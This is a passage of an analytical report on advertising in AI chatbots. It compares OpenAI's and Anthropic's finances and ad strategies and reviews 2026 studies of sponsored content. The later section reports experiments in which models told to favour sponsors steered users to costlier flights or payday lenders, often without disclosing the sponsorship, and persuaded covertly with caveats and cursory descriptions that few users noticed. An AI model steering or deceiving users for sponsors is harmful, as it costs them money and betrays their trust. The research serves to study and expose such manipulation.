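Battelle also calculated that if OpenAI's ad revenue then grew as fast as Google's did in its first five years, it would reach about $33 billion, still $67 billion short of its target.

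His starting point now looks too low. OpenAI will probably have earned about $0.9 billion from ads by the end of December and more than $1 billion by February, a year after its first ads. Doubling first-year revenue in his calculation, with everything else unchanged, doubles fifth-year revenue to about $66 billion. That is still a third below the forecast, and reaching it would require OpenAI to match one of the fastest expansions in business history from a much larger base.

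Google took 15 years to reach $100 billion a year in ad revenue and Meta took 14, according to cafetechinenglish, which also cited an EMARKETER forecast that Amazon will get there in 2028, 12 years after it introduced ads. OpenAI's forecast allows less than five years. EMARKETER expects Apple to earn about $13 billion from digital ads in 2026, Microsoft $19 billion and TikTok $43 billion, according to Business Insider figures cited in Briefly's *OpenAI has a $25 billion opportunity in the ad business*. To meet its forecast, OpenAI would have to come close to Apple's 2026 figure next year, pass Microsoft's in 2028 and pass TikTok's in 2029.

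The market has also changed. According to Battelle, companies spent less than 5% of their marketing budgets on digital channels in 2001 and about 6% in 2006. Google and Facebook grew as advertising money moved online from newspapers and television. Digital channels now take more than 70% of marketing budgets, so much less is left to move. Google and Meta receive over half of digital ad spending, and together with Amazon and Apple they receive 63%. OpenAI would have to win much of its $100 billion from companies that have more data and experience and that depend on this revenue.

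### Could OpenAI take that money from Google?

More than three years after ChatGPT's release, Google's search ad revenue was still growing strongly, rising 19% to $60.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land. Any shift of advertising money to chatbots was too small to see in those results.

Investors were less confident in Google by autumn, and its shares fell more than 12% on 29 October, wiping out nearly half a trillion dollars of market value. Battelle wrote that Wall Street had finally seen proof that Google's main business was vulnerable as people moved from traditional search to AI answers. The fall is some evidence for OpenAI's optimism, because investors with a lot of money at stake now take the threat seriously. But $100 billion is about a third of Google's annual ad revenue, and people who give up traditional search may well move to Google's own AI tools.

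Advertising around AI will probably grow quickly whichever company leads. Axios cited an EMARKETER forecast that AI search would rise from 0.7% of US search ad revenue to 13.6% in 2029, and that OpenAI would supply a good part of the growth.

OpenAI's ad business also has room to improve. It is less than a year old, and it started selling ads in most of its current 89 countries in August or later, so those countries have contributed only a few months of revenue. In October, OpenAI was hiring from Meta and cutting prices, according to the headline of The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices*.

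The price cuts could help or hurt. Cheaper ads attract small businesses, which Google and Meta rely on. OpenAI's revenue rose tenfold between March and August even though the price of a view had fallen by more than half. But expansion abroad will probably push the average price down further. Most of the next 1.75 billion users would live outside the US, many of them in countries where people have less to spend and advertisers pay less to reach them.

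Users may not be much of an obstacle. EMARKETER's *OpenAI projects $2.5 billion in ad revenues this year* (2026) cites a Forrester survey in which 83% of online adults said they would keep using free AI answer services if ads appeared, and only 6% said they would switch to a paid version without ads. But people don't always predict their own behavior well, and their answers might be different if they saw four ads a day. EMARKETER warned that even the most receptive users could lose trust if ChatGPT showed too many ads or made them too personal.

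### What would have to happen in 2027

The shortfall in 2026 means OpenAI's ad revenue has to grow faster in later years to meet the forecast. If ads bring in $0.9 billion this year, revenue would have to grow about 12-fold to reach $11 billion in 2027, instead of the 4.4-fold growth in the forecast. To reach $100 billion by 2030, it would have to more than triple every year for four years.

Growth has already slowed. Between late March and the end of August, annualized ad revenue doubled about every seven weeks. It then took about 12 weeks to double from $1 billion to $2 billion. Some slowing is inevitable, since adding $1 billion is harder than adding $100 million, but OpenAI won't reach $100 billion a year by 2030 if growth slows much more.

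Suppose that ChatGPT's ads are earning $2 billion a year at the start of 2027, once the holiday spending is over, and that this annual rate doubles every three months. It would reach $32 billion by the end of December, and revenue for the year would be just under $11 billion, close to the forecast. If the rate doubles every six months instead, it would reach $8 billion by the end of the year, and revenue would be about $4.3 billion. OpenAI would then have to multiply its ad revenue by 23 in three years to reach $100 billion in 2030.

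OpenAI's ad revenue therefore has to grow almost as fast throughout next year as it did this autumn, with no holiday season to help until the last few weeks. On that path, it would reach an annual rate of about $8 billion by the end of June.

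## How far do customers and finances explain the two choices?

Customers and finances explain most of why ChatGPT has ads and Claude doesn't. OpenAI serves hundreds of millions of people who pay nothing, and it is spending cash much faster than it planned. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and has a small consumer audience, so ads would currently add less than 1% to its revenue. These circumstances explain less well why Anthropic publicly promised to keep Claude ad-free.

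The table's figures for Anthropic's revenue, profits and commitments come from its S-1, which it amended on 2 November to add third-quarter results. Most of OpenAI's figures come from leaks and from what it has told investors.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | About $12.4 billion |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
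| Annual pace | $68 billion (third quarter times four) | About $50 billion (end of November), some 20% under plan |
| Share of revenue from businesses | About 80% (June) | About half (end of September) |
| Weekly users | – | More than 1 billion (end of August) |
| Share of US internet users, 2026 forecast | 5.4% | 36.6% |
| Share of users who pay | – | About 10% (autumn) |
| Operating result | $974 million profit (second quarter), $567 million loss (third quarter) | $13.5 billion loss (third quarter) |
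| Cash flow | $2.6 billion coming in (third quarter) | $45 billion going out (forecast for 2026) |
| Cash | $146.6 billion, including a credit line (end of September) | About $130 billion (end of September) |
| Computing commitments | $895 billion (November) | About $750 billion up to 2030 (forecast from earlier in 2026) |

The revenue gap is smaller than it looks. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) notes that Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. If a customer paid $100 through a cloud company that kept $20, Anthropic would record $100 and OpenAI might record $80. OpenAI's half-year figure is also an estimate, calculated from second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion and growth of 18%.

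No accounting difference of that kind could explain the gap in losses. Leaving out stock-based pay, OpenAI lost $10.9 billion in the third quarter, spending about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. On a similar basis, Anthropic spent about 85 cents. Anthropic's official result was still a loss, which the company blamed mainly on $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

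Both companies have promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. Anthropic's total is larger, but Rijo describes it as spread over the next two decades, which averages about $45 billion a year. OpenAI's $750 billion is due by 2030, according to Yang (2026) on the Chinese news site DoNews. Spread evenly over the five years from 2026, that is $150 billion a year, three times its current annualized revenue.

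### What free users cost

A Free user who asks twice as many questions costs OpenAI roughly twice as much and still pays nothing. Ad revenue can grow with use, because each conversation is another chance to show an ad.

OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users, according to the Chinese finance site Jinrongjie (2026). That leaves roughly 900 million weekly users who don't pay. At the pre-holiday pace of $2 billion a year, ads bring in about $2.20 a year for each of them. The true figure is a little lower because some of the money comes from ads shown to Go subscribers, who pay.

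Whether 4 cents is enough depends on what an answer costs, which OpenAI doesn't seem to have published. The table below uses invented costs and assumes that a free user asks 20 questions a week.

| Assumed cost per answer | Cost per free user per year | Cost of 900 million free users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cents | $1.04 | $0.9 billion |
| 0.5 cents | $5.20 | $4.7 billion |
| 1 cent | $10.40 | $9.4 billion |

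On these assumptions, ads pay for free use only if an answer costs less than about a fifth of a cent. A short reply from a small model might cost that little, but a long reply from a large one probably wouldn't. OpenAI can also reduce its costs by limiting free messages, as it does for users who turn ads off.

Free use accounts for only part of OpenAI's spending, though. The forecast cash burn of $45 billion is about 80% higher than the company expected in February, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Yang attributes much of it to computing contracts and hardware, including a custom chip code-named Jalapeno and a consumer device. Ads will bring in roughly $0.9 billion in 2026, equal to 2% of the cash burn, so OpenAI's finances this year would be almost the same if it had cancelled the ad program in the spring.

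Ads matter much more to OpenAI's plans. In July it told investors to expect a cash outflow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). The ad forecast that Axios reported in April totals $191.5 billion over the same five years. If the July plan still relied on that forecast, OpenAI would need almost 70% more outside money without ads, ignoring the cost of selling them.

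The plan therefore gives OpenAI a strong reason to show investors a growing ad business long before ads pay for much. OpenAI also needs those investors now, as Dina reports that it is still trying to close a $20 billion funding round and that borrowing is expensive because the major agencies haven't rated its credit. The round values OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, about 25 times its annualized revenue. If investors valued ad revenue at the same multiple, $2 billion a year from ads would support $50 billion of that valuation.

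According to Park (2026) on the Korean news site iNews24, OpenAI responded to December reports that its revenue had stalled by pointing to its ads, which it plans to expand further.

### Why a seller to businesses has little use for ads

Anthropic's costs also rise with use, but so does much of its revenue, because it charges by usage. Ads would be hard to add to that business because often nobody is looking at a screen that Anthropic controls. For example, a program may send a request to Claude, which returns code that another program runs.

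In the 12 months to the end of September, about 250 customers each paid Anthropic at least $10 million, according to the S-1. Together they paid at least $2.5 billion, more than ChatGPT's ads would earn in a year at their pre-holiday pace. The research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which comes to roughly $8.3 billion.

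Even light business use earns far more per user than advertising. Claude Enterprise users who don't write code account for under $75 a month in spending on average, according to the S-1, as reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). An office worker whose employer spends $50 a month on Claude brings in $600 a year, about as much as 300 ChatGPT users bring in through ads.

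However, OpenAI now sells mostly to businesses too. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in early November that business customers supplied most of its revenue (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Jinrongjie puts the split at about half and half, after business sales doubled in the third quarter. OpenAI was still expanding its ads to 89 countries during the autumn, which suggests that a company's mix of revenue does not decide whether it sells ads.

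The number of free users explains the two companies' choices better than their mix of revenue does. Serving 900 million free users costs OpenAI the same however many business contracts it signs, and advertisers will still pay to reach those users. Anthropic could earn half its revenue from consumers and still have little to offer advertisers if it had few consumer users.

### What Anthropic gives up

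How much money does the pledge cost? EMARKETER expects 5.4% of US internet users to use Claude in 2026 and 36.6% to use ChatGPT, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Claude's audience is therefore about 15% as large as ChatGPT's. If Claude earned as much from ads per user, then at OpenAI's pre-holiday pace it would earn:

$2 billion × 5.4 ÷ 36.6 = about $295 million a year

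In the third quarter Anthropic took in about $184 million a day, so a year of ads would have been worth less than two days of sales. Lower prices on new models and discounts in contracts reduced its revenue by more than that, about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

The result changes a good deal with the ad revenue used for ChatGPT and the year used for Anthropic.

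| ChatGPT ad revenue assumed | Claude's share at the same rate per user | Compared with Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion, the pace before the holidays | $295 million | 0.4% of its third-quarter annual pace |
| $3 billion, the pace after Cyber Monday | $443 million | 0.7% of its third-quarter annual pace |
| $2.5 billion, OpenAI's forecast for 2026 | $369 million | 4% of its run rate at the end of 2025 |
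| $100 billion, OpenAI's forecast for 2030 | $14.8 billion | 22% of its third-quarter annual pace |

The third row best reflects what Anthropic thought it was giving up in February. Its run rate was only $9 billion at the end of 2025, and it went on to lose about $1.7 billion from operations in the first quarter. Giving up 4% of revenue would have been a real cost for a company losing money, but not a large one given how fast it was growing.

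The last row shows why the pledge could become expensive. Its figure is based on OpenAI meeting its forecast, which looks unlikely, and on Claude's audience staying the same size relative to ChatGPT's. EMARKETER's forecast is much lower, at $5.41 billion in ad revenue for all US chatbots in 2030. If Claude's share of that revenue matched its share of the combined users of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, it would bring in about $420 million.

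The estimate has other weaknesses, and they don't all push in the same direction:

- EMARKETER's percentages cover only the United States, while OpenAI's ad revenue comes from many countries. If Claude is less popular abroad, $295 million is too high.
- A user is anyone who uses the product, however rarely. If more of Claude's users have a subscription or use it through an employer, fewer of them would ever see an ad.
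- Claude's users may have more money to spend, or more say over what their companies buy. Advertisers might then pay more for each of them.
- A small audience is harder to sell, because Anthropic would need much of the same ad technology and sales staff as OpenAI to reach far fewer people.

The calculation also treats Claude's audience as fixed. Ads could have paid for a more generous free version or a cheap plan like Go, and either might have attracted millions more people. Nate Elliott of EMARKETER told MediaPost that Claude was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform". The lack of a cheap plan may be one reason, so Anthropic is also giving up growth that no current figure can measure.

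But the pledge may also earn Anthropic money. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, $295 million is about 0.4% of revenue. Anthropic would gain overall if the pledge won or kept more than that in profitable business because companies trust an assistant with no advertisers behind it. OpenAI also keeps ads off its business plans, so a buyer who reads the plan details would see little difference, but not every buyer reads them. The Super Bowl campaign suggests that Anthropic expected being ad-free to attract customers.

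Anthropic could also afford to wait for revenue. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion by mid-2026 and still had $131 billion of it. Its listing then raised more than $100 billion according to Dina, but $81 billion according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

Some of that money came from companies that sell ads. Google and Amazon run two of the world's largest advertising businesses, and both own stakes in Anthropic, supply much of its computing power and resell its models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). In one quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded more income from its Anthropic stake than from advertising.

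### Google, Microsoft and Perplexity

If audience and finances decide which companies sell ads, they should also explain the choices of Google, Microsoft and the AI search company Perplexity, but they do so only partly.

In January 2026, days after OpenAI announced its ad test, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, said Google had no plans to put ads in the Gemini app. Gemini seems well suited to ads, since EMARKETER expects 27.4% of US internet users to use it in 2026, five times as many as Claude, and no company has more experience selling ads than Google. Google's plans could change quickly, and Hassabis made no promise like Anthropic's.

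Google was already showing ads beside its AI-written search summaries and in AI Mode, so it hadn't rejected ads near AI answers. It could keep them out of one app because its search ads earn enough to cover the cost of that app's free users. OpenAI has no other source of profit to cover the cost of its large free audience, so it has less choice about when to start showing ads.

Microsoft's choice is harder to explain by its customers and finances. Like Anthropic, it sells mostly to businesses, and it is very profitable, yet it has shown ads in the consumer version of Copilot since 2023, when the product was called Bing Chat. Microsoft already had advertisers and an ad system for its Bing search engine, so adding ads to a chatbot cost it little. Its business version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, launched without ads.

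Microsoft's example suggests that a company that sells to businesses can still have a use for advertising, because it can keep ads away from those customers and show them to everyone else. Anthropic could do the same with Claude's free version, but it has no ad business, and the audience is probably too small to justify building one.

Perplexity's audience is the closest in size to Anthropic's, but the company has far less money. It began testing ads in November 2024, as sponsored follow-up questions under its answers. By February 2026 it was phasing them out, and its executives said they worried that ads would make people doubt the answers.

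Perplexity's reasoning is close to Anthropic's own argument, and Perplexity had tried advertising. But it also had few users to show ads to, so it may have been easy to put trust first. It may have retreated from ads because they damage trust in an assistant, or because they earn too little at its size to be worth any damage. Its retreat does rule out the idea that a company short of money will always choose ads.

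Three circumstances seem to matter across the five companies: how many people use the product for free, whether another business can cover the cost of serving them, and whether the company already knows how to sell ads. These explain OpenAI's decision well and Anthropic's fairly well. But with only five companies, it is easy to find circumstances that fit after the fact.

### Conviction or a cheap promise?

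Claude's lack of ads doesn't show whether Anthropic sincerely opposes them or would earn almost nothing from them, because either kind of company would leave them out. Distinguishing them requires evidence of something the two kinds of company would do differently.

The best evidence would be Anthropic refusing ads when they were worth a lot, which hasn't happened. It is currently turning down ad income equal to roughly 0.4% of its revenue. Ads might become worth much more to it if Claude gained several hundred million free users, or if OpenAI's ads earned anything like $36 per user, the amount OpenAI's 2030 forecast requires.

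A record from before January 2026 would also help, such as a large advertising offer that Anthropic turned down. The pledge describes no such offer, and Anthropic published it 19 days after OpenAI's announcement, when it was most useful as marketing. The timing doesn't make the reasons insincere, because a company has little need to explain why it doesn't sell ads until a competitor starts selling them.

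Anthropic's objections to ads also apply to metered usage and sales commissions, but it relies on metered usage for much of its revenue and hasn't ruled out commissions. This is the best reason to doubt that the pledge rests on a general principle about incentives, since those who believe a principle usually apply it even against their own interests. Anthropic may still sincerely hold a narrower principle, that no outside company should be able to pay for a place in a conversation.

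Rijo writes that Anthropic's original S-1 filing "never mentions advertising". Companies use these documents to warn investors about decisions that could hurt profits, so the omission is a small clue that Anthropic didn't consider the lost ad revenue important, which agrees with the estimate above. People who bought shares based on the filing wouldn't have learned from it about a promise that might one day cost them billions.

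Some evidence suggests that Anthropic acted from conviction. It made the pledge in a quarter when it was losing money, and it gave up more than it needed to. It could have continued without ads, as it had since Claude's launch, and kept the option of adding them later. Instead, it made a public promise and advertised it during the Super Bowl, which made any reversal embarrassing. That risk of embarrassment is real, but a company that wanted only good publicity would have accepted it too.

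OpenAI's reasons need the same test. It says it sells ads to widen access, but a company that simply needed the money would say the same. If access comes first, OpenAI should be willing to lose revenue for it. Its free, ad-free option probably does cost it money, since it serves those users without earning ad revenue from them. The ban on ads near health and politics probably does too, because many advertisers would gladly spend there. OpenAI hasn't said how much either one costs.

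Free message limits that rise along with ad revenue would be stronger evidence. A need for revenue more easily explains the ads on Go.

OpenAI also puts revenue first in its latest guidance to staff. In a memo that became public in early December, Brockman made "time-discounted revenue" the company's "north star", according to *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). Discounting normally means that a dollar counts for less the later it arrives. At a discount rate of 20% a year, for example, $100 earned in four years counts as $48 today.

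In January OpenAI had said that it put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. The two statements are compatible if losing users' trust would cost the company more later than the extra ads would bring in now. But discounting future losses makes that condition harder to meet. At a discount rate of 20% a year, an ad format that earned an extra $1 billion in 2026 would look worthwhile even if it lost the company $2 billion of business in 2030.

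## Do ads change an assistant's answers or its users' trust?

Experiments have found that chatbots often promote sponsored products when a company tells them to, and that most users don't notice. These experiments tested ads embedded in a chatbot's answers, while OpenAI says it sells only ads that are separate from the answers, so they don't show that ChatGPT's ads do any harm. The evidence on separate ads is much more limited and consists mainly of polls taken before most people had seen one, a few outside studies and OpenAI's own statements.

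### Do models favour sponsors when told to?

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The site's instructions encouraged, but did not require, each model to favour a few sponsoring airlines. When a customer asked for a flight, the model could choose between a cheap one and a sponsor's flight that cost almost twice as much. The researchers picked the sponsors at random so that a model's bias for or against particular airlines wouldn't distort the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

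Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The table gives average rates for some of the study's newest models.

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% |

Claude did best of these five, but it still sent more than one in four customers to a flight that cost nearly twice as much. Newer versions have replaced all five models and may behave differently.

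Models recommended the sponsored flight to well-off customers 64% of the time and to poorer ones 49% of the time. To find out what drove their choices, Wu and colleagues varied the customer's wealth from $400 to $200,000 and the site's commission from 1% to 20%. They then fitted this formula to the results:

log-odds of a sponsored recommendation = α + β × (cheap fare − sponsored fare) ÷ wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored fare

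Log-odds express a probability as a number that can take any value, positive or negative. Here α is the model's basic tendency to favour the sponsor, β its sensitivity to the customer's loss and γ its sensitivity to the company's gain. Suppose the fares are $600 and $1,300. The extra $700 is 175% of the poorest customer's money and 0.35% of the richest customer's. The company earns $13 at the lowest commission and $260 at the highest.

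Most models took the customer's wealth into account but responded less consistently to the commission. They seem to have been following an instruction to favour sponsors rather than calculating how much money the company would make. A company that wanted embedded ads could therefore get them by giving the model a sentence or two of encouragement, without any prices.

In another experiment, the customer asked the assistant to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored alternative in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the setting and the customer, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. The paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for Claude 4.5 Opus. In the lower set, Claude brought up the sponsor with 28% of the poorer customers and half of the well-off ones.

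The models didn't misstate fares or flight times, but on average, 65% of the responses that mentioned the sponsored flight didn't disclose the sponsorship. The figure was 89% for GPT-5.1 and 98% for Claude, so the model that promoted sponsors least in the first experiment was also one of the least likely to disclose them.

Wu and colleagues also told the models to consider only the customer's interests. This helped with many models, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. Companies therefore can't assume that telling a model to put users first will cancel out an instruction about sponsors.

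Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on 12 models. Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, and two older OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. The worst results came when a user in financial distress asked for help and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest. The two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the other ten did so in 958 of 1,000. Wu and colleagues had found that the newer GPT-5.1 did so 71% of the time.

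Users can protect themselves from the expensive flight quite easily by first asking for a neutral comparison table. When Maier and colleagues tested this, sponsored recommendations fell to 1% for the open-weight models and to zero for OpenAI's. But a user has to suspect a problem before asking for the table, and someone desperate for a loan may not think of it. Maier and colleagues concluded that only safety training by the developer could fix the payday-loan result.

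Testing faults can also distort these percentages. Maier and colleagues first measured a sponsored rate of 4.7%, although the original results implied about 65%, because the model grading the answers ran out of space and returned blanks. They found three such faults, each of which shifted a result by tens of percentage points. The general finding is solid, since two teams reached it with mostly different models, but a gap of a few points between two models means little.

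All these experiments put the sponsor's wishes into the instructions of the model that writes the answer. OpenAI says it keeps ads away from the model that writes ChatGPT's answers, so the results show what ChatGPT might do if OpenAI abandoned answer independence. They also apply to Claude when a retailer uses it to build a sales assistant, because the retailer writes the instructions.

### Do ChatGPT's answers favour its advertisers?

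Ads probably don't change an assistant's answers much, judging by the little that outsiders have measured. Seer Interactive's *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* looked at 3,697 ads and found that the advertiser also appeared in ChatGPT's answer only 5.4% of the time. Usually, ChatGPT recommended one brand and an ad for a different one appeared underneath. If OpenAI were selling places in the answers, advertisers would presumably appear in them far more often.

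That figure could still reflect a small bias. If the same companies had appeared in 3% of such answers before they started advertising, 5.4% would be a large increase. Without such a comparison, the study can rule out only obvious favouritism.

The research company SE Ranking ran more than 50,000 commercial prompts, and ads appeared on about 26% of them, Search Engine Land reported. Every ad was below the answer, with no competing ad beside it. About one in seven ads were essentially unrelated to the prompt. This mismatch is bad for advertisers, but it is also weak evidence that the answers aren't written to suit the ads.

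Search Engine Land, however, described a case in which a sponsored retailer appeared more prominently among ChatGPT's recommendations. One case can't show whether the ad influenced them, because large retailers buy many ads and are also obvious shops to recommend.

Simulated accounts could test this better. Lurie, Encarnación and colleagues created 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts to study which users see ads, and found that lower-income users were more likely to see them, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Researchers could have similar accounts ask identical shopping questions, half with ads on and half with ads off. Different brands in the two groups' answers would be evidence of bias. But if OpenAI had trained the bias into the model itself, both groups would get the same slanted answers and the test would miss it.

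### Do users notice embedded ads?

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 frequent ebook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

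| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

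The detection score measures what share of the books a participant named as promoted were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero. If participants had chosen books at random, about 20% would have picked a sponsored one.

Moving from a search page to a neutral chatbot made no statistically significant difference to people's choices, but their choices did change when the chatbot argued for a book. On average, the chatbot wrote 67 more words about sponsored books than about the others, and it added caveats to the unsponsored ones. The tactics most closely linked to success were adding those caveats and describing the other books in a flat, cursory way, both of which a reader watching for excessive praise could easily miss.

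Only 22% of the people who talked to the persuasive chatbot said they had noticed any bias, though those who did were usually right about which books it had favoured. But spotting a paid recommendation doesn't fully protect users. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out that they still can't see what the assistant would have recommended if nobody had paid.

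The five models, including Claude Opus 4.5, showed no statistically significant differences in resistance. Claude was relatively restrained in the flight experiment, but the instructions there only encouraged the model to favour sponsors, whereas here they told it to persuade. Claude may show less restraint when the instructions are firmer.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels like those on shopping sites are far from sufficient, but their results don't show that labels are useless. The warning and labels lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, in an experiment designed to detect differences of about 10. Given the standard errors, the true effect could plausibly range from a 12-point reduction to a 1-point increase.

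Other experiments on warnings have had mixed results. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to flatter them. Warnings about the flattery made people trust the chatbot slightly less but had little effect on its influence over them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that, in a test of about 1,500 people in conversations about public policy, disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. About a fifth of those who received the disclosure couldn't recall it afterwards.

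The wording may explain part of the disagreement, because a "Sponsored" label describes the book, while a disclosure of intent describes what the chatbot is trying to do. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants saw the labels but didn't connect them to the chatbot's arguments.

The book experiment is a limited guide to shopping. The average book cost $7.40, and most participants took a $1 bonus instead of their book, so they can't have cared much which one they got. Someone choosing a laptop would probably compare more carefully. On the other hand, the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, while a real advertiser would try to promote something the user was already inclined to want.

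The chatbot in this study did its promotion only within its recommendations, so even labeled promotion was embedded advertising. The version with neutral descriptions comes closest to ChatGPT's ads, and it barely changed what people chose.

### How far could covert steering go?

Two studies from 2026 give a rough range for how persuasive AI can be. At the high end, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI persuaded people better than debate champions did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result matters most for advertising because people gave their own money.

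*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

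Covert persuasion worked much better in the book experiment than in the political one. In the book experiment, open persuasion raised sponsored choices by 34 points compared with the neutral chatbot, and covert persuasion raised them by 14, about 40% as much. In the political experiment, covert argument achieved only about 5% as much as the open conversation. The 1-point result alone may therefore understate how much an assistant could influence users by quietly favouring advertisers.

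Purchases probably differ from political opinions in several ways. Many people have held their views on economic policy for years and share them with their friends or party, while few are loyal to a brand of worktop. An advertiser only has to sway a choice between similar products when the user asks for advice, not change the user's beliefs, and it doesn't matter if the effect has worn off a week later. A user who wants to buy something also raises the subject unprompted, whereas economic policy may seldom come up in ordinary use.

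Price works in the other direction, because people about to spend $1,000 have more reason to check elsewhere than people making a donation or buying a cheap book. For expensive goods, the effect of covert steering may therefore be closer to the political result.

An advertiser might pay for a shift of even 1 percentage point in what users choose. If a million people ask an assistant which running shoes to buy, moving 1% of them to another brand gives that brand 10,000 more sales, and any one user would be very unlikely to notice.

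### Do separate ads lower trust?

People say they would trust an assistant less if it had ads, but most say they would keep using it. In an Ipsos poll of 1,085 US adults in February 2026, 63% agreed that ads would make them trust AI search results less, and 24% disagreed, according to Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows*. Only 36% thought ads would make buying things simpler.

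In Forrester's poll, 83% said they would keep using free AI services despite ads, which is compatible with 63% saying ads would make them trust the answers less. If both polls described the same population, at least 46% of people would trust the answers less and keep using the service anyway (63 plus 83, minus 100).

Both polls have weaknesses. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* is based on answers from 409 members of the firm's own online panel in the US, the UK and Canada, which were not weighted to represent those countries. Ipsos found that only a little over half of US adults had ever tried an AI search tool, so many of its respondents were judging a product they didn't use.

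A bigger problem is that Forrester ran its poll from 6 to 9 February, and ads first appeared in ChatGPT on 9 February. Almost none of the respondents had seen the ads when they predicted how they would react to them. Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials also ran that week, so some respondents may have been picturing the kind of ad shown there, such as a therapist recommending a dating site, rather than the kind ChatGPT shows, such as a labelled card under a recipe.

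Experiments with mock-ups get a little closer to the real product. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) reports that free users preferred an ad-supported version of ChatGPT, while paying subscribers preferred to keep subscribing. In one study, participants searched for discount clothes in a simulated ChatGPT and saw a text, image or video ad. But they knew the situation was imaginary, and they had no personal conversation for an ad to intrude on.

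Where the ad appears also affects how people feel about it. For *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed the same ad before, early in, late in or after the answer in 258 conversations. People compared these versions in pairs, with and without a sponsorship label, making 18,576 judgments. They tended to dislike placements that made the ad easy to notice, and labelling the ad shifted their preference towards the end of the answer.

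The tested ads were short passages of text inserted into or around an answer, not separate cards, but the results suggest that OpenAI chose one of the less annoying positions. They also point to a possible conflict over placement, because advertisers want people to notice their ads. If OpenAI needs more revenue from each user, an obvious option is to move the ads higher up.

OpenAI has data on how people behave, but has published very little of it. On 26 March, about six weeks after the test began, OpenAI said it saw "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that people rarely dismissed ads. It gave no figures and didn't say how it measures trust.

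The March statement would mean more if OpenAI had said whose trust it measured. Fewer than 20% of eligible users saw an ad on any given day then, according to gentic.news. If trust had fallen by 5 points among a fifth of users and stayed the same among the rest, the average for all users would have dropped by only 1 point, which is easy to overlook. OpenAI is well placed to avoid this problem by comparing randomly chosen users who saw ads with users who didn't.

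A low dismissal rate could mean that people don't mind the ads, but the rate can also fall when their opinion of the ads hasn't improved. People who dislike ads most can switch them off or leave, and then they no longer dismiss anything. Others get used to the card and scroll past it.

ChatGPT's audience kept growing after the ads arrived and passed 1 billion weekly users by the end of August, so ads didn't drive people away in large numbers. But people might keep using ChatGPT while trusting it less. A user who stopped mentioning debts or a failing marriage but still asked for recipes every day would still count as a weekly user. To detect that loss of trust, OpenAI would have to check whether people who see ads become less willing to discuss personal matters.

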